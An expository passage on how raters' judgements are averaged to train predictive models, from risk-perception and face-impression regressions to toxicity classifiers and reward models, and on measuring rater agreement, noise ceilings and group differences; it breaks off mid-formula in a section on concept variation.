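# Subgroup and cultural variation in the human ratings used to train predictive models

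## How models learn to predict the average rating

Many computer models predict human judgements, such as how risky people find nuclear power, how trustworthy a face looks, whether readers will find a comment toxic, or which of two AI answers people will prefer. No instrument measures these judgements, so researchers and companies ask people, called raters, to rate a set of items (words, hazards, faces, comments, AI answers). They then use the ratings to train a model that can predict ratings for new items.

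People disagree about all of these items. Psychologists who study judgement and engineers who collect labels for AI systems both usually handle this disagreement by averaging each item's ratings before training begins. The average can hide differences between individuals, social groups and cultures, and it depends on who gave the ratings.

### The table of ratings

The training data is a table with one row per rater and one column per item. In this invented example, four people rate three items on a scale from −100 (safe) to +100 (risky).

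| Rater | Nuclear power | Vaccination | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +60 | −70 | −90 |
| B | +20 | −20 | −100 |
| C | (none) | +60 | −80 |
| D | −20 | −50 | (none) |
| Mean | +20 | −20 | −90 |

Empty cells are normal. Most item sets are too long for one person, so each rater gets a random part of them.

The next step reduces each column to a single value, the target that the model will learn to predict. The target is usually the mean for ratings on a scale, and the majority label (the category most raters chose) for ratings by category. In the table, vaccination has a mean of −20. Its majority label is "safe" because three of the four raters put it below zero. Including Rater C, who finds vaccination clearly risky, raises the mean by about 27 points but does not change the majority label.

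An aggregate model predicts one average rating per item. Disaggregated data keep each rater's own answers, which are needed to work out later who disagreed with whom.

### From items to vectors, and from vectors to means

A regression needs numbers as input, so each item must first be converted to a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. Word vectors, also called embeddings, usually come from a neural network trained on a large amount of text. Word2vec, an early method, learns by predicting words from nearby words. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, typically of 300 numbers each. Other networks produce vectors for images.

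The model itself can be very simple:

y = w0 + w1z1 + ... + wdzd

Here y is the predicted mean rating of an item, z1 to zd are the d numbers in its vector, and the weights w0 to wd are the same for every item. Fitting the model means finding the weights that bring the predictions closest to the observed means. With 300 numbers per item and only 125 items, infinitely many sets of weights can reproduce the observed means exactly, but most of them predict badly for a new item, a problem called overfitting.

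Ridge regression, also called L2 regularisation, guards against it by putting a price on large weights. It chooses the weights that minimise

(sum of squared prediction errors) + λ(w1² + w2² + ... + wd²)

When λ is zero, this is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and every prediction moves towards the average rating across all items. A moderate λ lets the model use a feature only as far as the data support it.

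Researchers choose λ by cross-validation, which also measures how well the model predicts items it was not fitted to. In the ten-fold version, they split the items into ten parts, fit the model on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until each part has been predicted once. *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data* (Hussain, Mata and colleagues, 2024) predicted 292 properties of words, most of them human ratings, using a nested form with five parts. An inner loop selected λ from values between 0.00001 and 100,000, and an outer loop tested the model on words that had not been used to choose λ.

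The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the targets that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the overall average every time. Because the targets are item means, R² measures how well a model predicts differences between items, not between raters. If half the raters placed every item 30 points above its mean and the other half placed it 30 points below, a model could reach an R² of 1 and still miss every individual rating by 30 points.

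### Predicting perceived risk

Research on risk perception long relied on surveys. In the psychometric paradigm, which dates from the 1970s, people answer a fixed set of questions about each hazard, such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether the hazard kills many people at once, and how much dread it evokes. Researchers then use the mean answers to predict perceived risk. This method works only for hazards included in the survey.

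*Predicting Risk Perception* (Bhatia, 2019) replaced the survey answers with word vectors and mapped the vectors onto participants' risk ratings. The model could then predict the perceived risk of hazards for which nobody had collected data. The ratings covered 125 technologies, 125 activities and 200 sources of risk that participants had named themselves. The Word2vec vectors accounted for a considerable part of the variation in the ratings, though the survey answers generally accounted for more.

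Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, made the same comparison on a larger scale. Their data set, the Basel Risk Norms, covers 1,004 sources of risk, from vaccination to artificial intelligence. They recruited 1,506 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. Each person rated 100 of the risks from −100 to +100, giving about 150 ratings per risk. A separate sample of 2,360 people answered nine psychometric questions. The researchers averaged all responses by risk and fitted an elastic net, a relative of ridge regression that also penalises the absolute size of the weights and can set some to exactly zero. They scored each model with ten-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times.

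| Input to the model | Variation in mean risk ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Nine survey questions | 81.8% |
| Free associations | 74.9% |
| GloVe (word vectors from web text) | 71.9% |
| Word2vec (word vectors from news text) | 71.8% |
| BERT (a 2018 language model) | 67.7% |
| GloVe and free associations | 79.4% |
| Survey questions and free associations | 91.0% |

The free associations came from a project in which over 90,000 people named the words that came to mind when they read a cue word. These associations outperformed every text-based vector, although the text models had trained on about 100,000 times as much data.

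The survey model outperforms the word vectors, but it predicts one panel's averages from another panel's averages, so every new hazard requires new raters. The practical reason for building models from word vectors is that the vectors already exist for almost any word. Hussain and colleagues checked about 15,000 BBC headlines and found that 65% contained at least one word from the Basel list, while all of them contained at least one word covered by the combined text and association vectors.

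All raters spoke English as their first language. The analysis averages over men and women, and over younger and older people, which the paper lists among its limitations. A score of 91% means that the model predicts this panel's average very well, but the score would be the same whether the panel was nearly unanimous or deeply split.

### Predicting first impressions of faces

Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) applied the method to faces in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*. Their images came from StyleGAN2, a neural network that turns a vector of 512 numbers into a realistic photograph of a person who does not exist, so every face already had a vector. They generated about 10,000 candidates, screened out those with visible faults, and kept 1,004.

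They then recruited 4,157 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. In each session, a rater judged 100 faces on one attribute, plus 20 repeats to check consistency, by moving a slider between poles such as "trustworthy" and "not trustworthy". The raters received no definitions of the attributes. Of the 34 attributes, some were mostly physical (age, hair colour), some were social (trustworthy, dominant), and some depended wholly on the observer (familiar). At least 30 people rated each face on each attribute, giving more than a million judgements in all. The public release, *One Million Impressions* (2022), contains one file with the 34 means for each face and another with about 1.3 million raw ratings, so anyone can examine the individual ratings behind the averages.

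The authors fitted a separate ridge regression for each attribute, predicting its mean ratings from the 512 numbers. Most cross-validated R² values fell between 0.5 and almost 0.8, but "typical", "familiar" and "gay" scored lower. The low score for "familiar" seems to be due to the ratings rather than the model, since it was close to the maximum that their reliability allows. The authors suspect that familiarity is largely personal, and an average across raters can capture only what their judgments have in common.

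The fitted weights can also be used to alter faces. They form a direction in the space of face vectors, so adding a multiple of the "trustworthy" weights to a face's vector should make that face look more trustworthy. In 20 preregistered experiments with about 1,000 new raters, ratings rose with the size of the change in every case except one, in which real faces were altered to look more familiar. The regression had therefore found visual features that affect average impressions. The paper stresses that these impressions need not have anything to do with what a person is actually like.

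The model predicts the impressions of a population that the authors describe as "mostly White, North American". About 71% of the raters identified as White and 11% as Black. The ratings depend on who the raters are, most plainly when they judge how much each face "looks like you". The mean answer to that question depends on the panel as much as on the face, and a panel recruited in Lagos or Osaka would produce different targets for the same 1,004 images.

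### The models in use in 2025 and 2026

Word2vec, GloVe, BERT and StyleGAN2 date from 2013 to 2020 and are no longer current, but researchers still use regression to predict average ratings. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings of how strongly people experience Mandarin words through each sense and body part. They averaged the answers of their 378 raters and predicted the averages from text-based representations with simple regression models, reaching a mean rank correlation of 0.62. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses ridge regression with the internal representations of a large language model as input.

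For images, many researchers now start from CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with their captions. *Don't Judge Before You CLIP* (2025) adapts it lightly to a range of perceptual judgements, and Higashi's *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) uses CLIP's features to predict ratings of faces, artworks and photographs.

The larger change is that researchers can skip the regression and ask a language model for the rating. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) describes how. The prompt names the scale, explains its ends and requests a single number. If the probabilities of the model's possible answers are available, researchers can average the answers, weighted by probability. For example, a probability of 0.1 for "3", 0.5 for "4" and 0.4 for "5" gives a rating of 4.3. For the familiarity of English words,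 ratings from prompting alone had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a sample of human ratings, raised the correlation to 0.9. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same approach to perceived risk, deriving ratings of everyday events from the probabilities that a model assigns to the numbers 1 to 7.

A model's ratings can correlate highly with human ratings and still be too high or too low on average. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) compared human ratings of attractiveness with those of four commercial models (Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok), using 102 faces that 2,513 people had already rated. The models ordered the faces much as the people did, but their scores were too high and too close together. (The researchers work for a company that sells beauty advice.)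 A regression on human ratings corrects such an offset automatically, because w0 and the other weights adjust to the raters' scale.

Prompting also makes it harder to identify whose ratings a prediction reflects. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), a study of metaphor ratings, concludes that language models can so far only approximate an average participant, and that this participant represents a certain demographic. Peterson and colleagues could count their raters, but the mixture of people behind a prompted model's rating is unknown.

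### Toxicity classifiers, safety classifiers and reward models

The same step underlies several components of AI systems. For a toxicity classifier, the items are comments and each cell of the table holds "toxic" or "not toxic". For a safety classifier, which screens requests to an AI system or the answers it gives, the label is "unsafe". Developers who use human labels commonly take the majority label as the target, or the share of raters who chose it. A language model turns the text into a vector, and a final layer computes

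P(toxic) = σ(w0 + w1z1 + ... + wdzd)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Inside the brackets is the face and risk equation again. Developers usually adjust the language model along with the final layer, which gives better vectors and leaves the target exactly as it was.

Reward models, which developers train on human preferences and then use to train or select AI outputs, need one more step. Raters compare two answers, A and B, and the model assigns each answer a score s such that

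P(A preferred to B) = σ(sA − sB)

The standard model gives each answer one score for all raters, so it pools their preferences whether or not they conflict. If 70% of comparisons favour answer A over answer B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether seven in ten raters always prefer A or every rater prefers A seven times out of ten.

Some recent work on judging AI answers closely follows the original method. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) trains small predictors, called probes, on a language model's hidden activations and compares the probes' output with ratings on five-point scales or averages of such ratings.

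### What averaging does well

A single rating is a poor measurement because the rater may misread the word, slip with the mouse, or still be learning to use the scale. If such errors are independent and fall equally above and below the true value, they cancel out in the mean. When single ratings have a standard deviation of s, the mean of n ratings has a standard deviation of s/√n. For s = 24 points, that is about 11 points with 5 raters, 4 with 30, and 2 with the roughly 150 ratings behind each risk in the Basel data.

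Models perform better when the average ratings they are trained on are less noisy. Peterson and colleagues refitted their regressions with 5 to 30 ratings per face, and R² increased considerably for nearly all attributes as they added ratings, though the gains became smaller towards the end. The exceptions were age and femininity or masculinity, on which people disagree less. An average is also the right quantity for some purposes. For example, a health agency that wants to know which of two hazards worries the public more overall has little use for 1,506 separate answers.

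However, the formula treats every departure from the mean as error. Some people who consider vaccination dangerous today will still consider it dangerous next month. Their ratings reflect a stable opinion, and recruiting more raters does not cancel it out.

### When the panel changes

Suppose that two groups disagree about a new technology. Group 1 rates its risk at +40 and group 2 at −20, and for simplicity everyone within a group agrees. If group 1 makes up 70% of the panel, the mean is

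0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × (−20) = +22

With group 1 at 30%, it is

0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × (−20) = −2

The target has moved from fairly risky (+22) to neutral (−2), although the technology is the same and nobody has changed their mind. Neither number matches any panel member's own rating. A larger panel with the same composition would only estimate the average of the same mix of views more precisely.

In general, if p is group 1's share of the panel, the mean is −20 + 60p, so each increase of ten percentage points in that share raises the mean by six points. The result also depends on the choice of summary, because the mean turns positive once group 1 exceeds a third of the panel, but the majority label changes to "risky" only above a half. If group 1 makes up 40% of the panel, the mean is +4 and the majority label is "safe".

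In ridge regression with a fixed λ and a fixed set of items, the fitted weights depend linearly on the targets. A panel that is 70% group 1 and 30% group 2 on every item therefore yields 0.7 times the weights that group 1 alone would give, plus 0.3 times those of group 2. If a feature such as artificiality raises perceived risk in one group and lowers it equally in the other, its weight in an evenly split panel is zero, even though it affects ratings in both groups.

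Disagreement between groups is easy to mistake for bad data. In *Knowing You at First Glance*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) predict the personality type that voters on a website assign to well-known faces. They treat divided votes as uncertain labels and give zero weight in training to any vote in which the leading side has 75% or less. Training would therefore ignore a 70 to 30 split between two groups, even if each group was sure of its answer.

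Real panels contain more than one pattern of judgement. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) reanalyses individual ratings from 40 data sets, including Bhatia's risk studies and Peterson and colleagues' faces. It compares a model that maps the vectors to a single consensus with one that allows several consensuses, each with its own weights, and sorts the raters among them. The average R² was 0.33 with one consensus and 0.41 with several, and the single-consensus model was not the best fit for any data set. The gain in R² was zero for jokes (0.27 with both models), 0.03 for technological hazards and 0.10 for how outgoing a face looks. The algorithm clustered raters using only their ratings, not their age, gender or country, so the clusters need not correspond to any social group.

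## Measuring how much raters agree and what their disagreement consists of

Two people may rate an item differently because one gives high ratings to everything, because they hold different opinions of that item, or because one clicked in the wrong place. An average mixes these causes together, but with individual ratings researchers can estimate how much of the variation each cause accounts for. They can then estimate how closely a new panel of raters would reproduce an average, and how well any model could predict that average.

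### Splitting a rating into parts

In the invented table of risk ratings above, Rater C put vaccination at +60. The three item means averaged −30, and vaccination's own mean was −20, which is 10 points higher. Suppose that C rates a long list of hazards 25 points above everyone else on average. Someone with C's general level and an ordinary opinion of vaccination would then answer +5. If C rated vaccination many times and the answers averaged +50, another 45 points would be C's settled opinion of vaccination, and the last 10 a passing deviation:

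+60 = −30 + 10 + 25 + 45 + 10

The general form is

rating = overall mean + item + rater + rater-by-item + error

Every term after the overall mean varies across the table. If the terms are independent, their variances (written σ²) add up to the total variance of the ratings, and the share due to one part is

share = σ²(part) / [σ²(item) + σ²(rater) + σ²(rater-by-item) + σ²(error)]

Researchers usually estimate these variances with a mixed model, a regression that treats the items and raters as samples from larger populations and estimates how widely their effects vary. In the R package lme4 it takes one line:

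rating ~ 1 + (1|item) + (1|rater) + (1|rater:item)

Each bracket adds one set of effects, and the remainder is error. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* adds terms for the rating occasion, because people in the study rated some images more than once and may answer differently the second time.

If the data record each rater's group, the model can include a group term and a group-by-item term. These capture what members of a group have in common, so the rater and rater-by-item terms capture only differences within groups.

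| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Item | Everyone finds nuclear power riskier than chess |
| Group | One group rates every hazard higher |
| Group-by-item | One group finds vaccination riskier and nuclear power safer than the other does |
| Rater | One person rates every hazard higher than the rest of their group |
| Rater-by-item | One person fears vaccination more than their group and their own general level would predict |
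| Error | The same person gives a different answer next week |

The item part is the shared variance, and the rater-by-item part is the clearest case of idiosyncratic variance. The rater part is ambiguous. Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022), in *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, point out that two people can rank faces identically while one gives higher numbers, and that the numbers alone do not reveal whether that person sees happier faces or reads the scale differently. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* therefore counts only the rater-by-item part as idiosyncratic. A common summary, the beholder index, does the same:

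beholder index = σ²(rater-by-item) / [σ²(item) + σ²(rater-by-item)]

An index of 0.5 means that personal and shared taste contribute equally.

All of these shares depend on the choice of items. Item variance is larger for a list that runs from chess to nuclear power than for a list of twenty similar chemicals, even if the same people rate both. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, obtained a beholder index of 0.31 for attractiveness, compared with 0.49 in an earlier experiment. They suggest that raters agreed less in the earlier experiment because the faces were all aged 16 to 37, which left fewer differences for raters to agree on.

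A factor that helps explain ratings may explain little of the disagreement between raters. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians judged whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. Which criterion they were judging accounted for 15.8% of the variation in their verdicts, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed.

### Why raters must rate some items twice

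When each rater judges each item only once, a rater's settled opinion of an item can't be distinguished from an accidental click, because the rater-by-item term and the error term can be estimated only as a sum. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) notes the same confounding in its own design, which has one observation per cell. Adding raters does not separate the two terms, since each new rater also judges each item only once.

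A second round of ratings from the same raters separates disagreement between raters from inconsistency within each rater. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 70% of comparisons favour answer A. If 70% of raters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, everyone repeats their choice in the second round. If instead each rater has a 70% chance of choosing A each time, independently of their earlier choice, only about 58% would repeat it (0.7² + 0.3²).

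For ratings on a scale, the comparison uses two correlations across items. Both ignore a rater's general level, so the rater part drops out:

one rater, two occasions = [σ²(item) + σ²(rater-by-item)] / [σ²(item) + σ²(rater-by-item) + σ²(error)]

two different raters = σ²(item) / [σ²(item) + σ²(rater-by-item) + σ²(error)]

The difference between raters' correlation with themselves and their correlation with each other is the share of stable personal taste. Kramer and colleagues had students rate 200 photographs of faces twice in one session, with ten students per trait. For how masculine or feminine an unfamiliar face looked, raters correlated at 0.87 with themselves and 0.79 with each other, so personal taste explained little of the variation. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. By the formulas above, about 37% of the variation in dominance ratings was shared, 25% was stable personal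 taste and 38% was noise. This split is rough because a variance decomposition also counts differences in how widely raters spread their answers, which correlations ignore.

People who label text often contradict themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) gave US raters 50 short texts in each of four labelling tasks and repeated the tasks two weeks later. Sixteen people completed both rounds.

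| Task | Same rater, two weeks apart | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Raters changed about a quarter of their answers when they answered the same questions again, and even the most consistent person changed 18.5%. If the raters had been interchangeable, two different people would have agreed as often as one person agreed with themselves, so the gap between the columns reflects stable differences between people. For offensiveness, two different raters disagreed about 32% of the time, only six points more than the roughly 26% that inconsistency alone would have produced. The gap is widest for judging whether one sentence follows from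 another, a question that many researchers regard as objective.

The study deliberately used texts on which earlier raters had disagreed, so ordinary texts would probably produce fewer reversals. Low agreement between raters with high self-agreement was meant to identify subjective items, and low agreement of both kinds was meant to identify ambiguous ones, but the data did not support this. When two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their categories did not explain either kind of agreement, and they often disagreed about the categories.

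Few studies ask raters to label the same items twice. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. Preferences between AI answers seem no steadier than other labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and favoured the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Because slight preferences were unstable, the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer "much better".

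For categorical labels, the decomposition uses the log-odds of an answer. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) applied it to 500 sentence pairs that four raters had labelled and explained, then reviewed two months later. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus label, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74) than between raters (0.30). When they defined it as a label that the rater later rejected, the standard deviation was 0.05 between items and 1.19 between raters. The last figure is based on only four people, but the contrast shows that the definition of an error can determine whether errors vary mainly by item or by rater.

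Retests can overstate how consistent raters are, because raters may remember their first answers. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* estimated this effect for beauty ratings and found it small. In two studies that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, consistency fell as the time between ratings grew. Some of that fall may come from people changing their minds, which a simple retest counts as error.

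### Why a high Cronbach's alpha says little about individual agreement

Many studies report agreement as a single number, Cronbach's alpha. Psychologists designed it to measure the reliability of a test with many questions. In rating studies the raters take the place of the questions, and alpha estimates the reliability of their mean rating, meaning how closely a second panel of the same size would reproduce it.

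The mean of k raters keeps all of the item variance but only 1/k of the rater-by-item and error variance. Its reliability is therefore

σ²(item) / {σ²(item) + [σ²(rater-by-item) + σ²(error)] / k}

If r is the average correlation between two raters, this becomes the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

| Average correlation between two raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters | 50 raters | 100 raters |
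|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Cronbach's alpha can exceed 0.9 with ten raters who largely agree or with a hundred who barely agree. Averaging across raters removes stable differences in personal taste as well as occasional mistakes, so a high alpha does not show that those differences are small.

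Kramer and colleagues had raters judge how much each face looked like their own mother or father, a trait on which they had no reason to agree. Two raters' judgments correlated at only 0.08, but ten raters produced an alpha of 0.48. By the formula, alpha would exceed 0.9 with 104 raters.

Published studies also show that averaged ratings can be highly reliable when individual raters agree much less. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports beauty ratings of images whose averages correlated at 0.976 between random halves of the raters, while two individuals correlated at 0.40 on average. *The Nonlinear and Gender-Related Relationships of Face Attractiveness and Typicality* describes agreement on three face judgements as "very high" because the alphas were 0.98 to 0.99. An alpha of that size shows that the averages are reliable enough to train a model on. To tell how much individuals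 agree, readers need the average correlation between two raters, or at least the number of raters, so that they can estimate that correlation from alpha.

Cronbach's alpha and ordinary correlation both ignore whether some raters give higher scores overall than others. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three Bangla speakers rate, from 1 to 5, how well emojis chosen by AI systems captured the emotion of a sentence. The three raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Their ratings correlated at about 0.17, but Krippendorff's alpha, which does penalise differences in overall scores, was 0.014, close to chance.

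### Fourteen judgements by 354 raters

*Distributional semantic representations predict high-level human judgment in seven diverse behavioral domains* (Richie, Zou and Bhatia, 2019) reports almost every kind of agreement discussed so far for a single dataset. The researchers recruited 354 people in the United States and assigned each to one domain: personality traits, risks, people, foods, occupations, brands or consumer goods. About 50 people per domain rated 200 items from −100 to +100 on two dimensions, such as the taste and nutrition of foods. The researchers then used ridge regression to predict the mean ratings from Word2vec vectors, leaving out each item in turn. They also fitted separate models to each person's ratings.

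| Comparison | Correlation, averaged over 14 dimensions |
|---|---|
| Two raters | 0.34 |
| One rater and the mean of the rest | 0.60 |
| Mean of half the raters and mean of the other half | 0.88 |
| Model and the panel's mean | 0.77 |
| Model fitted to one rater and that rater's own answers | about 0.52 |

The model's 0.77 and the human figure of 0.60 have different targets, so the higher number doesn't necessarily mean that the model outperforms people. The 0.60 includes the noise and personal taste of a single rater, while the model is scored against a mean, and averaging removes most of both. Richie and colleagues say that the correlation between halves, 0.88, may be the more sensible comparison.

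That figure describes half a panel. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2 gives the reliability of the full panel: 2 × 0.88 / 1.88, or about 0.94. The noise ceiling follows from it. A model that knew every item's true value would still miss the noise left in the panel's mean, and its correlation with that mean would be

noise ceiling = √reliability

Here that is about 0.97. The model's 0.77 is roughly four fifths of the ceiling, so a better model still had room to improve.

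Starting instead from the correlation of 0.34 between two raters, the formula gives a reliability of 0.96 for 50 people, slightly above the earlier 0.94. The two figures differ because agreement varies greatly across the fourteen dimensions, and averaging before applying a nonlinear formula gives a different result from averaging afterwards. The correlation between halves was 0.97 for how much dread a risk inspires and 0.69 for how tasty a food is, which implies that two raters would correlate at about 0.57 on dread and only 0.07 on taste. A panel of about 50 people still gives a usable average for both.

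By the same reasoning, a perfect model of the average rating would explain only about a third of the variance in one person's ratings, even after adjusting for that person's general level and spread. If two raters correlate at 0.34, about 34% of the variance in a single rater's answers is shared, and a perfect model of the mean would correlate with that rater at √0.34, or 0.58. The observed correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the rest gives nearly the same result, since 0.60² is 36%.

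A model fitted to one person could exceed that limit, because it can learn the person's stable taste. The individual models reached 0.52, or about 27% of the variance. Richie and colleagues do not report how well the aggregate model predicted individuals, but a rough calculation from the other correlations suggests just under 0.5, so fitting each person separately seems to have improved predictions only slightly. Each individual model had at most 200 noisy ratings to learn from. Since nobody rated an item twice, we cannot tell how much of the remaining two thirds was taste that a better model could have predicted.

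### Getting the noise ceiling right

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers randomly split the raters into two halves, average each half's ratings for every item and correlate the two sets of averages. They repeat this for many random splits, apply the Spearman-Brown formula to the average correlation and take the square root.

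Some papers underestimate the highest correlation a model could reach with the mean rating. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the reliability of the mean as this ceiling, when it should use the square root. With a reliability of 0.81, a perfect model would reach 0.90. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), which compares AI predictions of viewers' emotions with human ratings, uses the correlation between half-panels as its ceiling. For arousal in one image set that correlation was 0.69, which implies a true ceiling of about 0.90. The paper concludes that its best model, Gemini-3-Flash, falls short on arousal because of a real weakness, and the higher ceiling strengthens that conclusion. The same correction makes the model's scores on other emotions, which the paper puts at 98% or more of the ceiling, somewhat less impressive.

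A ceiling can sometimes be estimated without individual ratings. If a data set gives each item's mean, standard deviation and number of raters, the squared standard deviation divided by the number of raters estimates the noise in the mean. *Visual Affect Analysis* averages this quantity over the items, subtracts the average from the variance of the item means, and divides the result by that variance to get the reliability. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a ceiling for data in which some items get noisier ratings than others, and shows that the square of this ceiling estimates the correlation between two repetitions of the whole study.

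### How many raters and how many items

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, extends these calculations to several sources of variation at once. Researchers first estimate the variance from each source. They then use those estimates in a decision study, which calculates how reliable a different design would be without collecting new ratings.

The emoji ratings of Sadab and Sakhawat show why this is useful. Each of their three raters judged the output of eight AI systems for 290 sentences, 6,960 ratings in all. Among the sources of variation that they treated as random, rater accounted for 29.1%, rater-by-item for 22.9% and item for 7.3%, with 32.6% left as residual noise. The purpose of the study was to rank the systems, and the reliability of a ranking from r raters and n sentences is

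G = S / [S + SR/r + SN/n + SNR/(nr)]

S is the variance between systems, SR is the variance due to raters differing about systems, SN is the variance due to systems differing from sentence to sentence, and SNR is the remaining variance.

With three raters and 290 sentences, G was 0.34. Removing one rater changed the top-ranked system in two of the three possible cases. With three raters, no number of sentences would bring G to 0.8, because SR is divided only by the number of raters. Using 27 raters with the existing 290 sentences would bring it to 0.8.

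This formula leaves out differences in how leniently raters score overall, because all three raters judged every system and a lenient rater raised all the systems' scores equally. In many data sets, each rater sees only some of the items, and an item that happens to get lenient raters will have a higher mean. The rater variance then counts as noise too. It also counts when a decision depends on a fixed cut-off, such as removing every comment rated above 4, because a lenient panel changes how many comments exceed the cut-off.

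*SCRIBE* (2026) uses a reliability measure that includes rater differences in this way. For its three sets of ratings, the expected correlation between two single ratings was 0.40, 0.27 and 0.25. With eight ratings per item, the reliability of the mean rose to between 0.72 and 0.84.

### Group averages and individual members

A group-by-item difference describes averages, so inferring from it what a particular member thinks is an ecological fallacy. The standard example comes from the 1930 US census. States with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy rates (a correlation of about −0.46, after later corrections), because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate. But among individuals, the foreign-born were slightly more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of +0.12). In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement between raters,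 Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn against making the same mistake with labels, because a rater's demographic group does not reliably predict that rater's answers.

Suppose two equally large groups rate the offensiveness of a comment, and their means differ by 0.3 within-group standard deviations. Each mean lies 0.15 from the overall mean, so the variance between the groups is 0.15², or 0.0225, compared with 1 within them. Group membership therefore accounts for 0.0225/1.0225, or about 2%, of the variance. If the ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group gives a higher rating than a random member of the lower group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups had the same mean. Knowing a rater's group reduces the typical error in predicting their rating by about 1%.

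The gap is not negligible either, because averaging cancels the differences between individuals but not the difference between groups. With 500 raters from each group, each group's mean has a standard error of about 0.045 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.3 standard deviations is clear in the averages that a model learns from.

A gap of this size can also change a decision. Suppose raters call the comment offensive when their reaction passes a point halfway between the two group means. Then 56% of the higher group and 44% of the lower group will call it offensive. A platform that follows the majority would remove the comment if it asked the higher group and keep it if it asked the lower group.

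The relative difference is larger for strong reactions. About 2.3% of the lower group score more than two standard deviations above that group's mean, and about 4.5% of the higher group score above the same point. A platform that looked only at the average reader would miss that severe offence is nearly twice as common in the higher group.

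## How groups differ in judging concepts and risks

Groups can differ in the overall level of their ratings (the group effect), in how they rank the items (the group-by-item interaction), and in what they take the question to mean. Each difference requires a different correction to an aggregate model.

| Difference | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Level | One group rates every hazard 10 points riskier | Give each group its own constant, w0 |
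| Ranking | One group fears chemicals more and sports less than the other does | Give each group its own weights, w1 to wd |
| Meaning | One group takes "risk" to mean danger, the other a gamble that may pay off | Reword the question, or ask about each sense separately |

Ratings alone often can't show whether groups judge the same quality differently or understand the word for it differently. People who think of gambles when they read "risk" will rank skydiving and share trading differently from people who think of danger. A model with separate weights for each group would reproduce both sets of ratings but hide that the groups had interpreted the question differently. Some researchers therefore study meaning directly by asking people to compare words, describe them or say what they bring to mind.

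### How many versions of "finch" there are

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, estimated how many versions of a common concept exist among people who use the same word. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and assigned half to a set of ten animals and half to a set of ten politicians. Each person in the animal group received one target, such as "finch", and saw all 36 possible pairs of the other nine animals. For each pair, they chose the animal more similar to the target. Every pair appeared twice, and people repeated their first choice 88% of the time. Because people chose between two options instead of rating similarity on a scale, their answers could not differ simply because some people give higher ratings than others.

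The researchers then sorted people into clusters with a method known as the Chinese restaurant process, which does not fix the number of clusters in advance. It starts from a preference for few clusters. If n people already have a place, the next person's chances, before the method considers any answers, are

P(join a cluster of x people) = x/(n + 1)

P(start a new cluster) = 1/(n + 1)

The answers can override this preference. The model assumes that two members of the same cluster agree on about 88% of choices, the same rate at which people agreed with their own earlier choices. Someone who agrees with a cluster much less often than that will probably be placed in another one.

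With about 100 people per word, the method found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. A sample of that size misses rare variants, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet caught. In its basic form it is

estimated total = S + [(n − 1)/n] × f1²/(2f2)

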